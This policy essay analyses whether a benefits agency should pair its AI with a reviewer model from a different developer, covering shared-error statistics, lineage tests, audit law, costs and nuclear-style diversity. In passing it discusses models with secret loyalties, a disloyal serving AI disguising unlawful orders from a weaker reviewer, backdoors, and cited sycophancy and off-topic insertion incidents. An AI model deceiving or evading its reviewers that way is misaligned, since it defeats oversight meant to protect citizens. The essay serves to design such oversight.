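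Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on two models' internal activity to predict which of the claims that both models had accepted were false. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. An agency could use such a ranking to decide which approved orders a lawyer should read. However, the detector was much less accurate on kinds of material it had not trained on, so it would need labelled legal examples. It also needs access to the internal activity of at least one of the models.

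### Separate origin and separate failure

Two models have separate origins if neither inherited weights from the other or from a common ancestor, and neither learned from the other's outputs. They fail separately if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other at most slightly more likely. Their origins are a matter of history, but whether they fail separately depends on how they handle a given kind of case.

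Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with the same design on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests correctly found no shared ancestry. Yet a gap in the training text would affect both models, and an agency that used one to check the other would probably see many of the same mistakes from both.

| Reviewer's relation to the serving AI | Expected result of a weight test | Shared honest mistakes |
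|---|---|---|
| Adapted from the same base model | Related | Probably many |
| Separate base model, trained on the serving AI's outputs | Unrelated | Probably many on the subjects it copied |
| Separate base model, trained on the same text | Unrelated | Probably many |
| Separate base model, little text in common, no distillation | Unrelated | Unknown until somebody measures them |

A requirement meant to catch honest legal mistakes should certify that the reviewer and the serving AI make different mistakes. The agency can test how many of the serving AI's unlawful orders the reviewer stops, using its own kinds of orders and without access to either company's secrets. Separate origin is only indirect evidence of this, and requiring it could exclude an accurate reviewer related to the serving AI in favour of an unrelated model that stops fewer unlawful orders. The certificate should name the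 two versions tested, give the share of the serving AI's mistakes that the reviewer caught and the share of lawful orders it blocked, and expire when either model changes.

Separate origin still matters for protection against secret loyalties, which a test on ordinary orders may never reveal. But no available test can certify that one model did not learn from another. The requirement should therefore make the developer declare the reviewer's lineage, with a penalty for a false declaration. Weight, query and watermark tests are well suited to catching false declarations because a positive result is strong evidence that one model derives from another. A negative result is weak evidence of independence, and agencies should not treat it as proof.

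### Who would do the checking

The two developers may be competitors, and neither will want to show the other its weights or training data. A public laboratory or an independent auditor could receive both sets of weights, compare them on a secure machine and release only the score. Thakur and Khoury's method suits this arrangement because it needs no training data. For the training-order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A watermark test requires the teacher's developer, or someone it trusts, to produce text using the secret key.

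Illinois is creating a group of auditors who might do some of this work. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Whether these audits could include a lineage statement depends on what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit that covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. The quoted words support the narrower reading. NYU Stern Center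 for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* also describes the narrower audit, in which the auditor verifies whether a developer has followed its own published framework, not whether its models or safeguards are good enough.

On the narrower reading, the audit would cover lineage only if the developer had put it in the framework. A developer could promise in the framework to record every model whose weights or outputs it used in training, and the auditor would then have to check whether it had done so. Such a promise would fit a framework that treats secret loyalties as a catastrophic risk. It would be harder to justify as protection against misread benefits rules, and the quoted clause gives developers no reason to volunteer it.

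The law's other rules would suit lineage checks well. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may impose confidentiality rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result.

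But the developer only has to publish a high-level summary of the report, which might leave out the fact the agency needs. An annual audit would also miss models that were released and changed between audits. And a smaller firm that adapts an open-weight model for legal work may not count as a large frontier developer, and so would need no audit.

The lineage statement therefore fits better in the agency's own contract. The contract could require the reviewer's developer to name the base model and every model whose outputs it knowingly used, update the list with each new version, and let an independent laboratory test the weights. An Illinois auditor could later confirm parts of the list if the developer had made lineage part of its framework. Harvey could sign such a statement for Tenet's legal training, but for Kimi K3 it could only pass on what Moonshot had told it. The contract should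 require Harvey to mark that part as unverified.

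## What a diversity requirement costs and how it could be limited

Asking Harvey to sign a lineage statement puts very little burden on the agency, but refusing to buy a reviewer because of its lineage can do the agency far more harm, since that reviewer may be the best one available.

### Different but weaker

Suppose the serving AI misses 10% of unlawful orders and the agency can choose among three reviewers.

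| Reviewer | Unlawful orders it would miss alone | Error correlation with the serving AI | Unlawful orders that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

Overlap from shared mistakes accounts for 2.8% of unlawful orders with the third reviewer, compared with 3.2% with the first. But overlap due to chance is higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.0%, so slightly more unlawful orders get through. These figures are illustrative because the miss rates are hypothetical and the correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests on ordinary claims.

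A small drop in reviewer quality can cancel the gain. In this example, the different reviewer loses its advantage when its miss rate reaches a little under 15%. If the serving AI and the related reviewer each missed only 2%, the different reviewer would lose its advantage at about 3.6%. The margin may be even narrower, because in one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, limited to families with several models, pairing across families lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.38. With those correlations, a different reviewer that missed 12% would do worse than a related one that missed 10%.

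The same study also supports putting accuracy first. A detector trained on two models' internal activity did no better than one trained on a single model's, and probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better than either. The researchers conclude that "better readers" find shared errors and that combining two models' activity adds nothing.

However, the table covers only honest mistakes. The earlier invented figures for secret loyalties gave the minister's allies a 2% chance of subverting any one developer, and a 25% chance of subverting the second if they had subverted the first. If a subverted model passes every order the minister wants, about 6.2% of the minister's unlawful orders would get through with both models from one developer, compared with about 5.0% with the weaker reviewer from a second developer. A somewhat weaker reviewer can therefore be worth buying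 for orders that an insider has reason to push through, even if it doesn't reduce mistakes on routine ones.

### Lawful orders that a reviewer stops

Reviewers also block some lawful orders by mistake, and diversity increases the number blocked. Suppose an agency has two reviewers, each wrongly blocks 5% of lawful orders, and either can veto. If they always make the same mistakes, they block 5% between them. If their mistakes are independent, they block 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 8.0%, and with 0.26 it is 8.5%. If the agency issues 9,900 lawful orders a week, about 495 are wrongly blocked when the reviewers' mistakes are identical and about 965 when they are independent.

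The agency could add a third reviewer and let the majority decide. This table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of unlawful orders and wrongly blocks 5% of lawful ones. For a correlation of 0.26, it assumes that the three share a single answer on 26% of orders and judge the rest independently.

| Votes needed to block | Unlawful orders passed, independent errors | Unlawful orders passed, correlation 0.26 | Lawful orders blocked, independent errors | Lawful orders blocked, correlation 0.26 |
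|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three (veto) | 0.1% | 2.7% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Two of three (majority) | 2.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 22.7% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

With the more realistic correlation, a majority rule passes nearly twice as many unlawful orders as a veto but blocks less than a sixth as many lawful ones. A majority rule also weakens a diversity requirement, because if two of the three reviewers are related, they can outvote the different one, which was bought so that it could dissent.

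The agency could escalate an order to a human lawyer when two reviewers disagree, so that one reviewer's dissent prompts further review but does not decide the case. It would issue orders that both reviewers pass and stop orders that both block. At a correlation of 0.26, this rule would block 1.5% of lawful orders and send 7.0% to a lawyer. It would pass 3.3% of unlawful orders, block 83.3% and send 13.3% to a lawyer.

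If the agency issues 10,000 orders and 100 of them are unlawful, its lawyers would have to review about 700 files a week. At 20 minutes a file, it would need six full-time lawyers. If it hired only two, they would probably approve most files without reading them properly, and the extra AI reviewer would then add little except delay.

### Price and delay

The models are cheap by comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). If a reviewer reads a file of 60,000 tokens, including the statute, and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict, one review costs 68 cents and ten thousand cost $6,800. The lawyers' work on 700 files would cost about $17,700 at $75 an hour.

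A second copy of the serving AI would be cheaper still, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read. The listed price for such text is $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the serving AI and its copy both began with the same file, the second reading would cost about 2 cents instead of 48, so buying the reviewer from another company would add about 46 cents an order.

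These figures are for a reviewer that reads one file and answers. A reviewer that searched records and tested its own conclusions would use far more tokens. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports an average cost of $26.54 per task on a broad set of benchmark tests. At that price, reviewing 10,000 orders a week would cost about $265,000, so the agency would have to choose which orders to review this way.

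An AI review adds little delay. TrustList gives Fable 5.2's output speed as 98 tokens a second, so it would write 5,000 tokens in under a minute. A fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Neither speed matters for an order that must wait fourteen days anyway. A minute could matter when the agency wants to freeze a suspicious payment, but the agency might act first and have the reviewer check immediately afterwards. Escalation to a lawyer causes much longer delays, because the lawyer may not open the file until the next day.

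Prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If legal review followed the average, a 68-cent review would cost about 5 cents after a year. But the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

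The agency would benefit fully only if it accepted the same quality of review each year. If the serving AI keeps improving, an old reviewer may fall too far behind to catch its mistakes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running frontier models had become more expensive even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. More recently, Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, far less than a 13-fold drop.

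### Costs that fall more slowly

A reader called Mira commented on Roodman and Bye's post that they had measured the price of thinking but not the price of trust, which includes retries, checks and human approval. Mira expects the price of trust to fall much more slowly. This seems right for a second reviewer, since most of the remaining costs are for people's time.

First, the agency has to give another company secure access. The agency's security staff must vet the company, set up accounts and logs, and agree on what happens after a breach. Every new connection also gives attackers another way in. A shared cloud service could reduce this work. Amazon and Microsoft both offer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the agency could reach both models through a supplier it had already approved. But an outage at that supplier would stop both models, and its staff might be able to interfere with both.

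The second company would also receive the recipients' files. The agency could remove names and addresses first, and the reviewer could still detect that the order skips the notice period. But without the addresses, the reviewer couldn't detect that most of the recipients live in districts that voted against the minister. Removing personal details therefore makes the reviewer worse at finding the kind of abuse that best justifies an outside reviewer. The agency could avoid the disclosure by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but this would require hardware and skilled staff.

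Re-testing may be the largest of these costs. Measuring shared mistakes precisely takes about 3,500 unlawful test orders if each model misses 10% of them. Running the orders through both models would cost less than $5,000 at current prices. If a lawyer took half an hour to write and check each one, the set would take 1,750 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The agency could reuse the set after an update, but only if neither developer had kept the orders from the first test.

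Using a reviewer from a second company also gives the agency a second update schedule to follow. If each company replaced its model twice a year at different times, the agency would need to run four tests a year, instead of the two it might need if one company updated both models together. The agency can test less often by keeping old versions. TrustList reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, so the agency could use that version for a year, but it would miss later corrections.

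### How nuclear regulators limit the demand for diversity

Nuclear engineers have faced similar costs for decades. A reactor has several protection systems so that one can fail without causing an accident, but a fault in shared software could disable all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2010, lists six kinds of diversity from Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994). Each kind has a rough equivalent at the benefits agency.

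| Kind of diversity | In a nuclear plant | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different people design or maintain the systems | Different people write the two models' instructions |
| Design | The systems solve the problem in different ways, such as with analog and digital equipment | A conventional rule-checking program works alongside the AI reviewer |
| Software | Separate teams write different programs for the same goal | The models have separate training |
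| Equipment | The systems use sufficiently unlike equipment | The models come from different developers and have different base models |
| Functional | Systems that do different physical jobs can each help to keep the reactor safe | The payment system refuses to stop a payment until fourteen days after notice |
| Signal | Different measurements can each trigger protection | The reviewer takes the notice date from postal records, not from the serving AI's file |

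The last two may be the cheapest, but a rule about developer, training and jurisdiction leaves them out. A few lines of code in the payment system would have stopped the original order even if every model had misread the statute. That code would not help with a pretext, or with deciding whether a message to an unopened account counts as notice. Functional diversity was the most common approach among the nuclear plants in the 2010 study.

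Preckshot also warned that buying from different manufacturers does not guarantee diversity, because two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board. Similarly, two legal-software firms may sell products adapted from the same open-weight model.

The NRC study sorts acceptable designs into three groups by how much their technology differs. The first group includes the Sizewell plant in Britain, where one protection system uses microprocessors and the other is analog. The second includes Olkiluoto in Finland, which pairs ordinary processors with programmable chips that work in a different way. The third group, where the technology differs least, uses different processors of the same general kind. Two language models from rival companies probably belong in the third group.

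The study acknowledges that nobody could measure how much any of this diversity helps. It recommends diversity based on expert judgment and established practice, and cites British research finding that deliberate diversity cannot be proved to make failures independent. It also warns that guarding everywhere against shared parts and the spread of faults can make a plant's systems "extremely complicated, inefficient, and potentially unreliable". An agency is better placed to measure the benefit of diversity, because it can run both models on thousands of test orders and count the mistakes they share.

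American nuclear rules have become more flexible. Under the 1993 policy that Preckshot quotes, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or a different function that would serve instead. Under the newer policy reflected in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the plant's owner may instead show that other measures would prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure would add little risk. The owner must provide a diverse system only if the risk is significant and the other measures are inadequate.

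The guidance divides equipment into three classes of safety significance. The system that shuts down the reactor is in the highest class and always needs a detailed assessment. A cooling unit for the control room needs less scrutiny, because the staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary. Equipment in the lowest class may need no detailed assessment if its failure could do no serious harm. But a minor system that connects to a more important one gets the same scrutiny as the more important one. Similarly, a program that formats letters at the benefits agency would be low-risk unless it could also change the payment file.

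The NRC accepts several alternatives to buying a new diverse system. An owner can rely on testing alone only after trying every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is impossible for a language model. An owner can also rely on an existing system, or on a human operator who has enough time and whose instruments are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the main system. A human lawyer could fill the operator's role at the agency, but not if the lawyer had only two minutes per file and read only the serving AI's summary.

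The guidance also covers false alarms, which can be worse than no alarm. If part of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the instruments show success, operators may need longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started. The benefits agency would have a similar problem if its reviewer blocked the letters but not the change to the payment file. Tenants would then lose their rent payments without a letter explaining why, so a block should stop the whole order.

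The nuclear guidance concerns hidden design defects, not people who deliberately corrupt two systems at once, so it is little help in deciding how much diversity would protect against a secret loyalty.

### Lighter forms of the requirement

The closest equivalent to the nuclear approach would apply the requirement only to high-stakes orders, perhaps those that the agency cannot easily reverse or that stop income for more than 100 people. If 2% of the agency's 10,000 weekly orders qualified, a thorough review at $26.54 each would cost about $5,300 a week. The agency would lose the second check on smaller orders, which can also leave a family unable to pay rent. Officials could split one order for 4,000 people into 400 orders for ten people each to avoid the review. The rule should therefore count orders with the same purpose together, and somebody outside the minister's office should decide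 which orders qualify.

Random samples are better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. If the same flaw appeared in 50 orders and a different reviewer checked a random 5% of all orders, there would be a 92% chance that the sample included at least one flawed order. The reviewer would still have to recognise the flaw, and if it had learned the same wrong rule, it would pass every flawed order it checked. Sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous order, which would have a 95% chance of escaping review.

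The agency could also use Gorbett and colleagues' detector to choose part of the sample. On one dataset, the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious included 78% of the false ones, whereas a random 10% would include about 10% of them. But an insider who learned how the ranking worked could word an order so that it ranked low, so part of the sample should stay random.

Requiring only disclosure of lineage would burden the agency least. The agency could still buy any reviewer, but it would have to publish what it knew about the two models' developers, base models and training on other models' outputs. A court or a tenant's lawyer could then give less weight to an approval from two closely related models. However, disclosure would not stop the agency from buying such a pair, and it depends on developers telling the truth.

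A ceiling on measured shared error would replace the rule about origin. Suppose the reviewer may pass no more than 40% of the unlawful orders that the serving AI misses. A reviewer from the same family that misses 7% of unlawful orders overall, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the serving AI's, would pass about 35% of the orders the serving AI misses and qualify. The weaker reviewer from another family, which misses 15% overall, would pass 43% and fail. A rule about origin would select the weaker reviewer and let more unlawful orders through. The ceiling also needs a limit on how many lawful orders the reviewer wrongly blocks.

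With a ceiling, the agency must pay for repeated testing and gives up most of the protection against secret loyalties. It could apply the ceiling to all its orders and also require a second developer for the few that an insider would most want to push through. For those orders, it might reasonably accept a reviewer that makes slightly more honest mistakes, if the reviewer still meets the ceiling.

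## Whether a small number of leading developers leaves enough difference

Requiring a second developer helps the benefits agency only if that developer sells a model good enough to review orders. The agency may have dozens of developers to choose from or barely one, depending on how it counts.

### Counting the suppliers

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, 47 developers made language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also counts eight developers that offer the best available performance at some price, up from two about three years earlier. That count overstates the choice of strong reviewers, because a developer can qualify with a cheap and fairly weak model if no better model costs as little.

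There are fewer leading developers when measured by market share. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, cites the research firm Sensor Tower in *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) and reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. The share probably reflects how many people use products such as ChatGPT, since *AI agents*, the regulator's English summary, presents it as evidence that a few companies have most of the users. The agency buying a reviewer can choose an unpopular model, so this figure is a poor guide to who could supply one.

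Quality rankings change quickly. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked the leading developers in this order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Eleven weeks later, Artificial Analysis placed Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A law that accepted reviewers only from the top three developers would have excluded Google in September and readmitted it in November. A minimum score on the agency's own test orders would be a more stable standard.

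The other requirements shorten the list much more. Suppose the agency is outside the United States, uses Claude as its serving AI, and would accept any of the seven developers in the September ranking.

| Requirement added | Developers that remain |
|---|---|
| A different developer | OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google |
| Not under the US government's authority | Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Not accused by Anthropic of distilling Claude | Z.ai |

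The agency would have to rely on Z.ai's own account of the rest of its model's lineage, and many governments would refuse a Chinese supplier anyway. Respondents to the French regulator's consultation called Mistral the only European alternative and said it could not match the American companies' investment. The agency could therefore meet a rule requiring different developers fairly easily in today's market, but if the rule also covered jurisdiction and lineage, it might not find a model it was willing to buy.

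### How far the alternatives trail

Open-weight models are the obvious way to widen the choice of developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are less encouraging. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. These are narrow skills, so the figures don't establish that the overall gap has grown, and they provide little evidence about legal ability. In Yang and colleagues' test of three countries' laws, two Chinese models beat GPT-5.6 on the hardest task.

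The leading open-weight models also come from several companies. In April 2026, models from Moonshot and Xiaomi each scored 54 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and one from DeepSeek scored 52. The best closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 57 to 60. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

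All of these open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models in general have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every frontier model in that period was American. The agency could look for an open-weight model from another country, but there are fewer to choose from. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, but these could not count as coming from a second developer if the serving AI was also from OpenAI.

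If open-weight models lag the leading models by a few months, that may matter less to a government agency than to a software company. An agency might test its serving AI carefully and then keep that version for a year. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would probably appear by about the middle of that year, and the agency could then replace a weaker reviewer with one that matches the serving AI. If the agency updated its serving AI every few weeks, the reviewer would never catch up.

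A reviewer from a different developer should also be compared with the one the agency would otherwise buy, which might not be the best model from the serving AI's developer. In Epoch AI's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 158.2 for GPT-5.5 and 148.7 for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The margins of error are several points wide, but an agency that planned to save money by using a smaller model from its serving AI's developer might do no worse with the open-weight model.

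### What separate company names hide

Rival developers share investors, suppliers and distributors. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. If the agency paired Claude with GPT, it would meet a rule requiring different developers, but Microsoft would have a financial interest in both.

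Anthropic also depends on competitors to distribute its models. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that customers can buy Claude through the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop their own models. The regulator calls for particular vigilance when large technology companies hold stakes in competing developers or form partnerships with them.

Further up the supply chain, the OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those figures are three years old, and Google and Amazon now make their own AI chips. Even so, two models with no common investor could easily run on the same chips in the same company's data centres.

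These ties threaten the agency's review in different ways, and only one of them is a likely cause of shared legal mistakes.

| What the two developers share | What could go wrong | Would it make them misread the law alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A shortage or security flaw stops both models | No |
| A cloud provider | An outage stops both models, or an insider interferes with both | Only if somebody tampers with them |
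| An investor | The investor presses both to keep a government customer happy | Perhaps, if both change their specifications |
| Training text | Both models learn the same repealed rule | Yes |

The agency can avoid some of these problems without finding another developer. It could run the reviewer on a different cloud from the serving AI, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. For high-stakes orders, it could also refuse to pair two developers if one investor holds more than, say, 10% of each. But a minority stake does not let an investor retrain a model, so the agency should not apply this rule if it would exclude the only accurate reviewer.

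A contractor between the agency and the developers may be a greater danger. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, warns that firms such as Palantir, which build other companies' models into government systems, could create a new dependency. If one contractor supplied both models and wrote their instructions, its staff could leave the fourteen-day check out of both sets, as the minister's staff could.

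The American developers are also subject to the same government. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone except American nationals. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Until then, a foreign agency that used one of these models as its reviewer would have had to send every order to a human lawyer. If the US government restricted two American developers in this way, the agency could lose both its serving AI and its reviewer on the same day.

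### Whether the models are too alike for the rule to matter

A sceptic could accept that all seven developers are separate companies and still deny that they offer real diversity. Like Spiro, prue points to shared designs, data and training methods, and warns that these could produce the same subtle flaw in several supposedly independent systems. In prue's imagined example, several governments' AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and officials trust the warnings partly because they agree.

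The measurements of shared error support much of this argument. Kohli, for example, found that nine judges were worth about as much as two independent ones. If the argument is right, the agency would pay a second company for much the same answer.

But the agency doesn't need the full independence that these results rule out. A reviewer that stops half of the unlawful orders the serving AI has accepted is very useful, even though a fully independent one would stop more. The small number of developers also matters less because of the ceiling on effective votes. If shared mistakes limit what even a large panel can add, having 30 good developers instead of five would do little to reduce honest mistakes.

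prue's own examples suggest that companies do differ in ways that matter. In spring 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, which OpenAI blamed on a change in how it rewarded the model, including its use of users' approval ratings. Around the same time, xAI's Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. prue treats both incidents as signs that AI in general is brittle. Yet each arose from something that one company had done, and a model from another company would have had no particular reason to behave the same way on that day.

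The number of developers matters for sabotage, even if it makes little difference to how often the models misread a statute. Suppose an attacker has subverted the serving AI's developer and one other, and the agency picks a reviewer at random for each order from the developers that remain eligible. The attacker's reviewer would get half of the orders if the market had three developers, but only one in six if it had seven.

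### Whether a weaker model can check a stronger one

The list of possible suppliers would grow from a handful to dozens if the reviewer could be much weaker than the serving AI. The Etzionis' circuit breaker depends on such a weak reviewer being good enough. The evidence suggests that a moderate gap in capability is tolerable when the reviewer can check the work directly, but much less tolerable when it has to judge arguments or find something hidden.

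There is some encouraging evidence that a weaker model can review a stronger one from another developer. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could separate GPT-5's good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly, although it scored 142.3 to GPT-5's 150.0 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. That gap is nearly as large as the one between open-weight and closed models in May 2026. However, a reviewer can often see from the code itself that a patch fails. A reviewer of benefits orders could check them in a similar way if it had the current statute and the date of the notice, but not if it had to decide whether the stated reason for an order was a pretext.

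Experiments on debate test a harder situation, in which the judge lacks information that the stronger models have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge could not read the whole story. Language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

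Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended this to mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one model, which may have been told to argue for a wrong answer. Debate worked better on every type of task. But when the judge already had all the relevant information, it did not reliably do better after hearing a debate than when it answered the question by itself.

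The agency's reviewer would normally be in the worse of these arrangements, because it reads only the serving AI's case for the order. Suttle and Lillis found that one-sided arguments sway some open-weight models very easily, so an agency with a weaker reviewer should have it reach a verdict on the facts and the statute before it sees the serving AI's reasons. A third model could then argue against the order.

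A weak reviewer is least likely to succeed against a strong model that is trying to hide something. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They considered an opponent 400 points ahead on a general chatbot rating, which means people would prefer its answer about ten times out of eleven. They estimated that, even with the best number of intermediate overseers, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code.

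The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is probably much smaller than 400 points, so these figures illustrate a risk that would arise if one developer gained a long lead. They still support the worry that an honest reviewer from another company could be too weak to detect what a disloyal serving AI had disguised.

The accuracy calculation still applies to unintentional mistakes, and a modest rise in the reviewer's miss rate cancels the benefit of choosing a different model family. The agency could accept a model several months behind the leaders if it passed the same test on the kinds of benefits orders that arise in practice, but it should not accept one merely because checking seems easier than drafting.

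### If one project builds every leading model

Even that standard might become impossible to meet if the market narrowed further. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink, partly because of cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company that has paid for one can serve extra customers cheaply, which favours the largest companies. Once AI can do AI research, the first company to reach that point could gain a large lead. A government might also merge the projects to protect them from spies or to pool their chips.

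A leading project could defend its position by buying up chips, lobbying to restrict its competitors or even sabotaging them. It might also keep its best models for internal use, so outsiders would not know how far behind they were.

The market has not clearly moved in this direction so far. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science benchmark. By September 2026, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies ranked above Google on Artificial Analysis's index. The measures differ, and Google recovered within weeks, but the number of serious competitors has grown. Forethought's prediction depends largely on what happens once AI research speeds up, so recent rankings cannot confirm or refute it.

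If a single national project built every strong model, companies could no longer check each other as Forethought recommends, because checking requires projects of similar ability. The project would also know more than any outside auditor about how to hide a secret loyalty. A fault or secret loyalty in one model might spread to every agency and the military at once.

A diversity rule that required different sellers, but not different developers, would not guarantee different models. To limit centralisation, Forethought suggests that several organisations could sell access to the central project's systems, which would preserve some competition in selling AI. But the benefits agency could then buy its serving AI from one seller and its reviewer from another, and get the same model from both.

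The project could keep some protection by letting a separate team, answerable to a court, train the legal reviewer. Forethought recommends dividing duties between teams in a similar way, with oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. A separate team would make it harder for one employee to corrupt both the reviewer and the model it reviews, but the project's head or the government might still control both teams.

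The agency could also keep a copy of an open-weight model from before the merger. Nobody could secretly alter that copy, and it could look up new statutes. It would probably still detect a skipped notice period years later, because the rule would be no harder to apply. But it would become steadily less useful against a serving AI that could make an unlawful order look ordinary. The fourteen-day lock in the payment system would keep working however far ahead the project got.

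Forethought grants that centralisation could have benefits, such as less racing between companies, more money for safety and better protection against theft. A government considering a merger should count the loss of credible outside reviewers as a drawback. No procurement rule could restore them afterwards, because the agency would have no second developer to buy from.

### Whether the rule could create more suppliers

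Governments might hope that a diversity requirement would help create the diversity it needs. prue proposes this for government AI in general and cites the US military's second-source policy for computer chips. prue writes that from the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required at least two plants to be able to make critical components, which helped build a strong chip industry.

The comparison with second-source chip makers supports only part of the argument. A guaranteed second contract can keep a second company in business, but second-source chip makers often produced the same design under licence because buyers wanted interchangeable parts. A similar policy for AI reviewers might sustain many resellers of one open-weight model, which would secure supply without adding diversity.

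Legal review alone would also bring in little money compared with the cost of building a leading model. At 68 cents an order, the agency's 10,000 weekly orders would bring the reviewer's developer about $354,000 a year. The developer would need a year's revenue from about 2,800 agencies of that size to cover a single billion-dollar training run, not counting the cost of running the reviews. If the agencies chose the thorough review at $26.54 an order, 73 would be enough. That many agencies might exist, but few would pay so much for routine orders, and falling prices would reduce the income every year.

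The rule would probably shift business among existing developers more than it would attract new ones. Suppose three companies supply 60%, 30% and 10% of agencies' serving AIs, and each agency picks a reviewer from the other two in proportion to their size. The companies would then supply about 32%, 48% and 19% of the reviewers. The largest company's share would be almost half lower, and the smallest company's would nearly double, which might keep a struggling third developer in the market. A fourth company would get no reviewing work unless it could qualify.

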